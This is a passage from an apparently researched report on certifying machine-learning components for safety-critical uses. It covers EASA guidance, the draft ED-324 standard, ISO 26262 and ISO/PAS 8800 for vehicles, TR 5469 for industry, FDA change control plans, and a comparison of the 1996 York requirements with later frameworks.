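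Comments closed in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, and AIN reported in 2025 that EASA planned to issue it during 2026.

EASA said in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying the concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with features that the ordinary rules do not cover. Manufacturers can therefore apply for approval before the final rules are issued, although they cannot know in advance exactly what EASA will require.

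### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

The committee that wrote AIR6988 has been preparing a standard to fill the gap AIR6988 described. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Its central concept is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. The committee treats the constituent as a single unit for assurance. For the traffic detector, it would include the model and the software that crops and scales each image, because a scaling mistake could make a good model fail.

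The constituent connects the two layers of existing standards. Its lifecycle runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers assess the hazards of the whole system in the conventional way and assign requirements to the constituent.
2. Under the new standard, the developers turn these into requirements for performance and data, prepare the data, and train and verify the model.
3. They implement the constituent in software and hardware, where the conventional standards still apply.
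4. They integrate it into the system and verify the result against the original requirements.

The number of objectives and the amount of evidence required depend on how a failure would affect safety. According to the committee's slides, "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A detector that must find 95 per cent of aircraft can therefore miss one and still be correct. The slides also describe a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These two ideas are compatible only if the performance requirement is itself safe. A 5 per cent miss rate might be acceptable if the misses are scattered, but not if they include every white glider.

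The first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before the model enters service. It excludes networks that keep learning in flight, as those on NASA's F-15 did, and models trained by reinforcement learning. A fixed model normally gives the same output for the same input, although EUROCAE's working group still refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. Fixing the model before service removes one difficulty, because the model that flies is the one the developers tested. They can retrain it on the ground, but then they need new evidence.

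Developers also cannot use the draft for a constituent that needs a higher level than DAL C, the level for "major" failures, such as those that considerably increase the crew's workload. For large aeroplanes, the usual limit for major failures is one in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule for tests without failure, showing this directly would take about 300,000 hours, or three years for a fleet of 100 aircraft each flying 1,000 hours a year. The equivalent for a catastrophic failure was 342,000 years of flight. Assurance levels do not depend on measurements like these, but the comparison suggests why the committee stopped at C. Even 300,000 hours would be a weak test of the traffic detector if most of them passed without another aircraft nearby.

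The limit may be less strict than it looks, because ARP4754 allows designers to give one component a lower level if an independent component has the higher one. A level C model could then contribute to a more critical function alongside a conventional runtime monitor, although the draft also restricts how designers may integrate models. EASA's proposed credit for net safety benefit might also reduce level B to level C in some cases, if the agency and the committee agree to combine the two schemes.

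The standard has taken longer than planned. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then opened a public consultation on 1 August, scheduled to end in mid-September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

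Even if the committee meets that date, developers will have to wait for some of the explanation until June 2027, when EUROCAE plans to publish the use cases, the supporting information and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require. The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security, and reports on those were also due at the end of 2026. EASA's guidance is therefore ahead of the industry standard. A company with a reinforcement-learning system can consult the agency's proposed objectives, but it has no standard for meeting them.

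### The American position and individual approvals

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal work on machine learning in about 2022, roughly two years after EASA's first roadmap. EASA wanted guidance in place before it approved the first applications, whereas the FAA prefers to learn from the applications companies submit. It handles new questions in issue papers, which record a certification problem and how the FAA and the applicant resolve it.

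The American approach makes the FAA and the company deal with a real product, which can expose problems that a general framework misses. But an issue paper belongs to one project, so the next company may not know what evidence the FAA accepted. The two authorities' approaches overlap, because EASA's special conditions also apply to particular products. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, published by Military & Aerospace Electronics, notes that both authorities are trying to adapt established safety principles to models that learn from data. The joint committee presented its draft standard at an FAA meeting in August 2025. A shared standard could save manufacturers from preparing different evidence for each authority.

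The clearest test of all this work would be an approved safety function that depends on a trained model. Traffic detection is an obvious candidate, because it was the main example in the second EASA and Daedalean project and can be introduced as advice to a pilot. The report by Cima and colleagues describes Daedalean's visual awareness system as "on a path to certification for airworthiness", which states an aim but does not show that an authority later approved the system.

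EASA's September 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities does not name an approved system either. It describes AI as "already being explored" in air traffic management, drones, maintenance and assistance to aircrew. The paper is a policy overview, so the omission is only weak evidence that no system had been approved.

The systems that EASA showed at its conference in Cologne that month were also cautious applications. Ryan reports that the agency had chosen ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition. The finalists included a cockpit system that helps crews organise information and compare options, a system that analyses safety reports, and one that helps engineers with certification work. The company behind the cockpit system emphasised that the pilot still makes the decisions.

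## Road vehicles, industrial equipment and medical devices, 2018–2026

Carmakers were already using trained models for driver assistance while their main safety standard, ISO 26262, was still designed for software written by people. The standard adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and grades safety requirements from ASIL A, the lowest integrity level, to ASIL D. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reviewed all of ISO 26262's software requirements to find out which still work for supervised learning. Alexander and colleagues used the results, together with the 1996 list, to check their own objectives.

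### How much of ISO 26262 still works

ISO 26262 assumes that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the risk from software to an acceptable level. Its software part lists 83 methods for achieving this rigour. Salay and Czarnecki saw two obstacles to using them on neural networks: nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like, and people cannot read a trained network as they read code.

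They measured the effect by giving each method *m* a weight *R*(*m*), which is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method and 1 if it recommends it. *C*(*m*) is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it does not. The usable share is then

*S* = Σ *C*(*m*)*R*(*m*) / Σ *R*(*m*).

With three methods weighted 2, 2 and 1, of which only the last two still work, the share is 3/5, or 60 per cent. The averages over the four ASILs were:

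| Component | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

Testers can run most tests without looking inside a component, but inspectors need to understand its contents. Both obstacles usually apply to a neural network that detects pedestrians, but the calculation does not cover that case. A second obstacle cannot make more methods usable, so the shares of usable methods in that case are at most 26 and 52 per cent.

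At every ASIL, developers must treat each failed software test as serious and assess it carefully. A trained model almost always fails some tests, so a detector that gets 200 of 10,000 images wrong would require 200 investigations. The standard accepts a very low failure rate for hardware, where nobody can eliminate random faults, but it does not accept one for software on inputs that developers have already tested.

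Salay and Czarnecki proposed that developers decide, before any training, whether a safety requirement can be completely specified. If it can, they must program it rather than use machine learning. Detecting all pedestrians within 10 metres needs machine learning, but engineers can program a system to detect all obstacles within 10 metres using lidar or radar. The obstacle requirement is stricter and often sufficient, but it doesn't help when a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which is a person.

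Developers who do use machine learning would write requirements for the data and the strongest partial specification they can. For example, anything 8 feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian, and moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right should not change the answer. The rule that a hotter winding must never lower the motor alarm's output is another partial specification. Such rules cover far more inputs than any training set, and engineers can use them in training, verification and operation. But a rule that mentions legs and a head doesn't make a pedestrian easier to specify, because legs and heads are just as hard to define in pixels.

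Other new requirements cover the choice of model, the training procedure and how the data is split. Developers would also have to analyse why each test passed or failed, since a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Most of the coding guidelines would no longer apply. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the forerunner of this study, had suggested that the standard describe each method's purpose instead of its details, which would allow other methods to be substituted.

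The proposals are meant for conventionally designed systems in which each trained model is one component. They do not suit a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Like the standard, they barely cover adaptation after release.

### Malfunctions and inadequate functions

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards caused by the limitations of sensors and algorithms, and by foreseeable misuse. It applies, for example, when the camera, computer and software all work as designed but the detector misses a pedestrian against a low sun.

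In the steering controller with six weights, a malfunction and an inadequate function can have the same effect. If an output weight is +0.6 instead of −0.6, the vehicle steers the wrong way. The controller has malfunctioned if a memory fault changed the weight, but if training produced it, the controller works as built and its function is inadequate. The two cases need different remedies. Engineers can detect the memory fault by comparing the stored weights with the approved ones, but a badly trained weight would pass that check.

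In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki noted that the draft of ISO 21448 dealt with performance limitations at the vehicle level but gave no corresponding requirements for software development. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, now supplies them. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how the documents fit together, using the example of a model that estimates a battery's charge. Developers first decide which parts of the product ISO 26262 still covers, then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its models. ISO 21448 also applies to functions that depend on complex sensors, such as cameras.

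### The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a worked case in January 2025. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, takes a detector through one pass of the lifecycle. Hawkins also co-wrote AMLAS, and the case uses the stop-sign detector from the AMLAS article. The main steps are:

1. **Safety requirements.** Engineers analyse the whole vehicle and assign requirements to the AI system. Its developers define the input space in two ways, as conditions on the road and as the format and resolution of the images.
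2. **Design.** They justify the type of model and choose measures to control its errors. They also examine how the vehicle's computer differs from the one used for development.
3. **Data.** They plan how to collect, check and maintain the data, look for gaps that could make the system unsafe, and trace each data requirement to a safety requirement.
4. **Training and selection.** They train candidate models, evaluate them and record why they chose one.
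5. **Verification and validation.** They test the model alone and in the complete AI system, with pass and fail criteria for every test. They then check that the safety requirements still hold in the vehicle.
6. **Operation.** They need safety requirements for measures that protect the system in service, and must be able to revise the data when use reveals gaps.

The developers build the safety argument as they develop the system. They must also tell the engineers responsible for the vehicle about any requirement that the AI system does not fully meet, or meets in only part of its input space. The stop-sign detector meets its performance requirement only up to a certain level of haze, so those engineers might have to restrict driving in fog.

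The requirements start from the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss in 1,000 miles. Hawkins does not give this number. If the limit were one miss in 10,000 miles and the vehicle passed 200 stop signs every 1,000 miles, it could miss only one sign in 2,000. The requirement for the detector, to find a sign in 95 per cent of frames, is much weaker because each sign appears in many frames.

A second requirement appears to allow false detections in up to 1 per cent of frames. At ten frames per second, that is up to 360 frames an hour, so other software has to filter out the false detections. A majority vote over several frames would not remove one that recurs in every frame, such as an advertising board that looks like a stop sign. Hawkins suggests that the vehicle could also use its GPS position to judge whether a stop sign is likely there.

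The third requirement is that the detector place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The detector's score measures position by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the vehicle estimates distance from the size of the box. If a sign is 80 metres away but the detector draws a box that would fit the same sign at 76 metres, the intersection over union is (76/80)² = 0.90, a close match, but the estimated position is wrong by 4 metres.

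Hawkins asks developers to show that any box that fails the score threshold also fails the distance requirement. The safety argument depends on the converse, that any box with a position error above 1.2 metres also fails the score threshold. In this example, a box can have a larger error and still pass the threshold.

The developers also had too few pictures of heavy rain, so they generated more with AI and checked a random sample. Hawkins allows artificial changes to the verification images as well. If the same tool draws unrealistic rain in both the training and verification images, the model could pass without ever being shown real heavy rain. In fog, the detector is meant to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, but the reported test includes no drivers.

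### Industrial uses of AI

Industrial engineers have less guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI that helps to develop safety functions. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) describes TR 5469 as a bridge between AI and IEC 61508, whose 2010 edition engineers generally read as advising against AI.

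TR 5469 first sorts uses of AI by their role in safety. The examples are invented and involve the factory motor, now fitted with a conventional cut-out that switches it off at a fixed temperature.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network replaces the cut-out and switches the motor off |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | A network looks for faults in the cut-out's sensor |
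| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function and can make decisions about it automatically | A tool sets the cut-out's temperature limit |
| B2 | Helps to develop a safety function, but cannot make such decisions | A tool suggests tests for an engineer to review |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network controls the pump's speed and so how often the cut-out must act |
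| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network plans when to order spare bearings |

It then sorts technologies into three classes by how far existing methods can assure them:

- **Class I:** existing methods are sufficient. An example might be a decision tree with ten rules that an assessor can read like ordinary code.
- **Class II:** existing methods cover only part of the work, and developers must add others. The motor alarm's small network might belong here, because engineers can prove some of its properties and test the rest on recorded events.
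- **Class III:** nobody can identify a sufficient set of methods. A network that keeps learning in service without fixed limits is a likely example.

Whether a technology can be used depends on both scales. There is no accepted way to use a Class III technology at level A1, but a factory could still use it at level D, because conventional equipment provides the protection.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies level D to a system that helps operators understand a hydrogen leak by predicting how the gas will spread. An independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic provides the safety function. The framework treats level D as permission to keep updating the model during operation.

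Level D seems lenient for this system. The independent shutdown gives strong protection against the hazards it can detect and stop. But if the model predicts that a room is clear, an operator may go in or delay an evacuation, and the shutdown cannot undo that decision. An assessor could reasonably argue for level C, or ask for evidence about how operators respond to wrong predictions.

### Ladkin's criticism and the documents still in draft

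Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects to how TR 5469 describes an AI system. TR 5469 divides the system into a model, which contains the knowledge, and an algorithm, which derives conclusions from the model and the inputs. It treats the algorithm much like a software library that engineers can often assure under IEC 61508.

Ladkin compares this with adaptive flight control, as on NASA's F-15. He argues that the model there describes the aircraft and its surroundings, and that a network uses this description to command the control surfaces. If the network is the "algorithm", it is nothing like a library, because it contains most of the learned behaviour and a wrong command from it can cause harm directly. Its output is also a command, whereas the output described in TR 5469 is a prediction.

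The committee does not seem to have published a reply, but part of the objection can be answered. Ladkin acknowledges that the report uses "prediction" only as an example. A flight controller can also be divided differently, with the trained weights as the model and the short program that multiplies them as the algorithm. The steering controller divides neatly this way, and its eight lines of code do resemble a library.

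That answer works less well when a controller learns in flight. Its learning rule is then part of the algorithm, and the example with a stuck roll-rate sensor showed that such a rule can be dangerous even when programmers implement it perfectly. Ladkin also points out that TR 5469 defines neither "model" nor "algorithm", so both readings are possible. He suggests assessing models by whether the questions put to them have definite answers, how accurate their answers are, and whether they can produce reasons that people can check.

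ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, will have three parts, on requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* shows that the guidance keeps the three broad uses from TR 5469. According to ISO/IEC, committee voting on the examples closed on 11 April 2026. The hydrogen study still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October.

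Rail engineers are moving more cautiously. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces part of a draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. The draft went out for comment in April 2026, with comments due by 26 June, and publication is expected in April 2027. It adds guidance, mainly on AI tools that help engineers write and test software, but no new technical requirements.

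The drafting committee thought it too early to relax the existing provisions. The committee listed four problems that it was not confident anyone could solve with current or emerging techniques: obtaining training data that is complete and accurate enough, verifying software whose structure people cannot analyse, checking that the software has learned the correct function, and dealing with deliberate attacks and models that do not capture causes. When a network performs a safety function, the program that trains it and the platform that runs it must still meet the ordinary requirements for the function's integrity level.

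### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

Medical device manufacturers often want to retrain a model after the device is on the market. In the United States, they must normally submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its model every few months could face a review each time.

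In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another submission. The agency's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024), recommends three parts:

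- a description of the planned changes, including whether updates are automatic and whether every device receives the same one;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

For example, software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might have a plan that allows retraining on new X-rays and the addition of two named types of scanner. The manufacturer could make these changes without a new submission only if the updated model passed the agreed tests. Detecting pneumonia as well would be a new use and would need a new submission.

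The plan must specify the statistical method as well as the threshold, or the manufacturer could choose whichever method gives the better result. Suppose the plan requires 95 per cent confidence that the model finds at least 88 per cent of collapsed lungs, and an update finds 372 of 400, or 93 per cent. The update fails under Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a lower limit of 86.9 per cent, but passes under a common approximation based on the normal distribution, which gives 90.9 per cent.

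Each additional update tested raises the chance that an inadequate one will pass, as with the 20 networks in the earlier example. The manufacturer also needs fresh X-rays for each test.

Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, is an early example of a device with a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. The FDA authorised the device in February 2020, before Congress created a specific legal basis for such plans. The agency highlighted the manufacturer's use of one in its January 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software.

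### What is binding

Most of these documents do not bind a manufacturer by themselves, although a law, regulator or customer may make one necessary in practice.

| Document | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | International standards | Voluntary, with requirements against which assessors can certify conformity |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification | Voluntary, with requirements an assessor can check, but not yet a full international standard |
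| TR 5469 | Technical report | Information only, with no requirements to certify against |
| TS 22440 | Draft technical specification | Its first part is meant to contain requirements |
| EN 50716 | European standard | Contains requirements that assessors can check; the draft amendment adds only guidance |
| Section 515C | US law | Binding |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Recommendations | Not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its authorised plan to avoid a new submission |

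The labels "report" and "standard" can be misleading. Ladkin notes that courts may treat even an informative report as evidence of good professional practice. The Bureau of Indian Standards has published the text of TR 5469, unchanged, as a national standard, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024).

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

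## The 1996 requirements compared with later frameworks

In 2019 a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, compared the York list with its own guidance on autonomous systems. This is apparently the only published comparison of its kind. Most of the group's 21 named contributors worked in industry. Alexander and colleagues chose the list partly because its age made it independent of recent trends in machine learning. The list had little influence on how they drafted their objectives, so agreement between the two would be some evidence that both covered the right subjects.

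### Six views of a computation

The group examined a trained model, together with the software and hardware that run it, from six points of view. It called them projections and adapted them from a scheme by a researcher named Faria. There are 22 objectives in all:

| View | What it covers | Number of objectives | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Changes after the model enters service | 3 | Inappropriate or unauthorised changes should not occur |
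| Experience | The training data | 4 | The data should capture the required behaviour |
| Task | What the system needs from the model, and how well the model provides it | 7 | Developers should measure performance objectively |
| Algorithm | The type of model and the settings for training | 4 | The model's behaviour should be explainable |
| Software | The programs that train and run the model | 2 | Software faults should not cause incorrect outputs |
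| Hardware | The computers that train and run the model | 2 | Developers should use appropriate hardware standards |

The views overlap on purpose. Suppose the factory replaces the motor alarm's processor with one that stores the weights less precisely. The hardware view covers whether the new processor calculates differently from the one used in training, and the task view covers whether the alarm still sounds in time. If the developers adjust the weights to suit the new processor, the adaptation view applies as well.

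Alexander and colleagues explain each objective and suggest optional ways of meeting it. They describe the objectives as necessary but not sufficient for a convincing safety argument. In 2019 nobody had used the objectives in practice, and they were the same for every integrity level.

### What the 2019 mapping shows

Alexander and colleagues matched 12 of the 18 York requirements to at least one objective and ruled the other six out of scope. They excluded staff knowledge altogether and assigned the network's interfaces to the system's architecture. They left four subjects to the system level: the effect on earlier safety assessments, the network's failure modes, the HAZOP procedure, and the HAZOP committee with its guide words. The guidance chapters on architecture and on the system, to which they had assigned five of the six requirements, were still blank.

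The group concluded that its objectives covered every relevant requirement, which is correct only because it had already classified the requirements they did not cover as out of scope.

The group also noted that every objective outside the adaptation view appeared in the mapping at least once, and took this as further evidence that these objectives were necessary. But four of these 19 objectives appear only as supporting entries in the row for failure modes, which the group had ruled out of scope. Without that row, only 15 have a counterpart in the York list. The other four concern protection against changes in the data (COM2-4), the limits within which performance holds (COM3-4), typical errors (COM4-2) and hardware faults (COM6-2). All four have counterparts in the group's second mapping, to the changes that Salay and Czarnecki proposed for ISO 26262, so the objectives may well be sound.

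Alexander and colleagues call their mappings "top-level and approximate", and several of the 12 matches are indeed loose:

- **The performance function.** The York list asks how this function works during training, but the matching objective is about measuring the model's performance. A team could count missed alarms accurately without disclosing that training had treated a missed alarm as no worse than a false one.
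- **Inputs and outputs.** The matching objectives cover the collection and processing of training data. They leave the processing of inputs in service to the system level. Neither objective would catch the scaling mistake at the motor alarm's installation, which an unambiguous description of the inputs would have prevented.
- **Data for FMEA and HAZOP.** The group matched this requirement to explainability and to the analysis of incidents. An investigator needs to know what the alarm did before an accident. A HAZOP team needs to know, before anyone uses the alarm, that its training data contain only two blocked-coolant events.

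The 1996 requirement for validation over the whole input space and its later counterpart cover the same topic but can differ greatly in rigour. The later objective is "an appropriate level of coverage", and one suggested method is to cover combinations of conditions. Suppose a team lists four conditions, such as weather, road type, traffic and time of day, with five values each, which gives 625 combinations. If every pair of values only has to appear in at least one test, 25 well-chosen tests are enough. Those tests leave 80 per cent of the combinations of three values untested, so a detector that fails only on wet country roads at night could easily pass.

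None of the three adaptation objectives has a counterpart in the York list, which the group attributed to the list's age. But none has a counterpart in the ISO 26262 proposals either, and those date from 2018. The group suggested that this was because the standard deals with a single release of a product. The same reason may explain the gap in the York list, since its requirements describe how to certify one network, and a retrained network could be certified again.

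Age is a weak explanation, because engineers in the 1990s knew that networks might change in service. The Aston guidelines included retraining as part of maintenance, and Paven deliberately excluded networks that went on learning after installation. York's requirement for quality assurance of the trained network may also be relevant to adaptation, because the first adaptation objective is similarly for developers to manage the weights as a separate item.

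### Did later versions fill the gaps?

In 2020, the group added objectives for architecture and for the complete system, or "platform". The version in SCSC (2022) has 44 objectives: 19 for the computation, 11 for the architecture and 14 for the platform. Adaptation is now part of the architecture.

The comparison with the York list hardly changed between 2019 and 2022. It still covers only the computation level and marks the same six requirements as out of scope, although the other two levels now have objectives. In 2019 the group matched the York requirement for a development model to COM5-1, then the objective on software standards. The 2022 table keeps that number, apparently by mistake, although COM5-1 is now the objective on hardware standards.

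The new objectives fill some of the gaps:

| York requirement | Nearest objectives in 2022 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces with the rest of the system | Tolerate failures in the parts that supply inputs (ARC1-1) and incorrect outputs (ARC1-5) | Little |
| Effect on earlier safety assessments | Specify behaviour that is safe despite faults (PLT1-4) | A check that the earlier assessment still holds |
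| Failure modes of the network | Tolerate faults inside the computation (ARC1-3) | An explicit requirement to list the failure modes |
| HAZOP procedure, committee and guide words | None that names HAZOP | All of it |
| Knowledge of managers and developers | Train users and maintainers (PLT3-3) | Any requirement for the people who build the network |

In the 2022 version, every objective applies at every integrity level, but a higher level calls for more effort and evidence. Developers should record and justify any decision not to use a plausible technique, with very strong reasons for the most critical systems. If the team with the motor alarm never tried to prove that a hotter winding cannot lower the output, a reviewer could ask why. This is more guidance than the York list provided, but it still doesn't set a pass mark.

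By then, several projects had applied the 2020 version. SCSC revised the objectives based on those projects' experience but did not yet consider them "proven through use".

In February 2024 Alexander and colleagues' working group moved its comparisons with other guidance into a separate document. The group aligned that document with the 2022 version of its objectives and does not plan to maintain it. SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) still excludes staff competence and assumes that developers will follow other standards for general safety engineering. The remaining gaps are therefore partly deliberate. The University of York's guidance on complex autonomous systems recommends the 2022 version as complementary reading, so a developer could combine the two.

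### Comparison with AMLAS, EASA and ISO/PAS 8800

The next table compares the York list with three frameworks from earlier sections. The grades are this report's interpretation, and no standards body has checked them. "Kept" means the framework contains a similar requirement. "Strengthened" means it requires clearly more. "Moved" means a different kind of requirement or another document now covers the subject. "Dropped" means the framework has no such requirement.

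The first column uses the numbering of the York list. The AMLAS numbers give the stage and then the objective, so 3.2 is the second objective of the data stage. The table uses the steps of the W-shaped process for EASA's concept papers, and the lifecycle steps from the section on road vehicles for ISO/PAS 8800. These step numbers are not official clause numbers.

| York requirements | AMLAS | EASA | ISO/PAS 8800 |
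|---|---|---|---|
| Goals (1) | Strengthened: 2.1, 2.2 | Strengthened: steps 1, 9 | Strengthened: steps 1, 5 |
| Training data (2) | Strengthened: 3.1–3.3 | Strengthened: steps 2, 8 | Strengthened: step 3 |
| Network type and performance function (3, 5) | Kept: 4.1 | Kept: step 3 | Kept: steps 2, 4 |
| Inputs, outputs and interfaces (4, 6, 9) | Kept: 1.1, 6.1 | Kept: steps 1, 7 | Kept: steps 1, 2 |
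| Staff knowledge (7) | Dropped | Moved: rules for organisations | Moved: ISO 26262 |
| Development model and quality assurance (8, 11) | Kept: all stages | Kept: all steps | Kept: all steps |
| Formal methods or rigorous argument for the software (10) | Moved: other software standards | Moved: DO-178C | Moved: ISO 26262 |
| Generalisation tests (12) | Strengthened: 5.1 | Strengthened: steps 5, 8 | Strengthened: step 5 |
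| Behaviour over the whole input space (13) | Moved: the defined environment, 1.1, 5.1 | Moved: the operational design domain, steps 1, 5 | Moved: the defined input space, steps 1, 5 |
| Effect on the system's safety assessment (14) | Moved: the system's safety process | Kept: step 5 | Moved: analysis of the vehicle |
| Failure modes of the network (15) | Kept: 6.1 | Kept: step 5 | Kept: step 2 |
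| HAZOP procedure and committee (16, 17) | Moved: the system's safety process | Moved: assessment of the aircraft | Moved: analysis of the vehicle |
| Data for FMEA and HAZOP (18) | Kept: 3.2, 4.1 | Kept: steps 2, 5 | Kept: steps 3, 4 |

Some of these grades are debatable. For example, AMLAS calls for a log of expected errors, which is similar to a list of failure modes but might omit a failure that never occurred in testing. The grades also do not show how binding each requirement is, and AMLAS is voluntary.

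### More demanding requirements for data

The York list has a single requirement for training data, which all three frameworks break down into separate activities with their own evidence.

One objective in the SCSC guidance is that processing the data must not introduce errors, which can be easy to miss. Suppose the coolant sensor stopped recording during one of the factory's two blockages, and the developers' software replaced the missing readings with the average flow. The network would then learn from a record in which the motor overheats while the coolant flows normally. The data would no longer represent the goal, even though the software worked as its programmers intended. Alexander and colleagues suggest treating such software like a development tool that can introduce errors into the product, so developers would need evidence that it is suitable.

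Labels can also be uncertain even when the labellers are careful. A person walking beside a bicycle could reasonably be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. If two labellers choose differently, the model learns from inconsistent examples, and its test score depends on who labelled the test images. A written rule would remove the inconsistency, but someone must also check that the rule is safe, because the vehicle may predict a pedestrian's movement differently from a cyclist's.

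Developers now often start with a model that someone else trained and adapt it to their own task. The York requirement applies to these models too but is much harder to meet, because the developers may not know what data the original model learned from. Alexander and colleagues ask developers to justify in the safety argument their use of such a model.

These additions strengthen the data requirement but, like the York list, leave developers and assessors to decide how many examples of a rare condition are enough.

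### From the whole input space to the conditions of use

The York requirement seems more demanding than later ones because it covers every input the network could receive. A team can meet much of this requirement for the motor alarm, but not for a network that takes camera images.

The later frameworks concentrate on the conditions in which the system will operate. This is a sensible change for camera-based systems, because a detector's response to random noise is weak evidence of how it handles rain.

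The disadvantage is that the developers choose the boundary and can leave out difficult inputs, such as images taken in mist. Under the York requirement, they would have to investigate how the network responds to such inputs even if they never intended to use them. The network still receives these inputs when a sensor breaks or the weather changes.

SCSC partly closes this gap by distinguishing the intended domain from the environment in which people may use the system. In its example of how the environment can remove a safeguard, a vehicle has a camera and a radar so that either can replace the other. In fog, the camera detects almost nothing. No component has failed and the vehicle may still be safe, but a single radar fault would now leave it without a usable sensor. An analysis of component faults that assumes clear weather would miss this risk.

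Alexander and colleagues also suggest measuring coverage inside the network, for instance by recording which combinations of units the tests activate. This would reveal more about a network than the statement coverage of its program. But a test can activate a unit without showing that the output is correct, so this measure has a similar limit to coverage of conventional code. Formal proof comes closest to the original York demand, at least for small networks.

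### Staff knowledge

None of the 18 objectives in AMLAS mentions the knowledge of managers or developers. Aviation and road vehicles have general rules that require competent staff, but these rules do not define what a competent person should know about neural networks.

Knowing how to interpret performance measures can affect safety. A manager without that knowledge might accept a network that is right 98 per cent of the time because it never sounds the alarm. Borg and colleagues found that people needed training to interpret the measures for object detectors.

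The best argument for leaving out staff knowledge comes from Kurd, Kelly and Austin, who objected to rules about team management because a qualified team can still build an unsafe network. Evidence about the network itself should therefore count for more. However, the later frameworks depend heavily on judgement. SCSC acknowledges that it sometimes uses words like "appropriate" and "suitable", and expects developers to explain how they interpreted them. A reviewer who doesn't understand networks can't judge whether the explanation is good. The York requirement may therefore matter more under these frameworks than under a standard with fixed pass marks, and it should cover reviewers as well as developers.

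### Hazard analysis of the network

The York list devotes five requirements to hazard analysis, but the later frameworks mostly leave HAZOP to the engineers who analyse the complete system. Leaving it to them avoids repeating established standards, and only an analysis of the complete system can show whether a wrong output would hurt anyone.

But an analysis of the whole factory might treat the motor alarm as a single component. Under the guide word "less", the team would record "the network output is too low" and recommend more testing. Without someone who knows the data, they would probably not trace the low output to the shortage of blocked-coolant events. The network's developers would then run their tests without knowing that this deviation was the most dangerous one.

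AMLAS and EASA's process both link model tests to the system's safety analysis, but these links mainly cover failures that occurred in tests or that someone already had reason to expect. In a HAZOP, analysts use guide words to consider deviations that no test has shown.

A full HAZOP of every network may not be worth the effort. A pedestrian detector, for example, can fail in only a few broad ways: it can miss a person, report one who is not there, put a person in the wrong place, or respond too late. Testing how often each failure happens might be more useful than a full HAZOP. But a short analysis before data collection could help developers decide which examples to look for, and this takes less work than discovering after training that some are missing. The analysis could start from the failure modes in the ECSS handbook.

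### What the York list left out

Some subjects that are missing from the York list were already familiar to other engineers in the 1990s:

| Subject | In the York list | In other work of the 1990s | In later frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | No | Retraining during maintenance, in the Aston lifecycle | Controls on updates and on learning in service |
| Operational design domain | Only a description of inputs and outputs | The range of each input, in Paven's rules | Conditions in which the system may work |
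| Monitoring in service | No, although extra outputs could support it | Warnings about unfamiliar inputs, in the Aston proposals; the safety bag | Monitoring of inputs, performance and new hazards |
| Security | No | Not in the published Aston or York proposals | Protection of data, models and updates |
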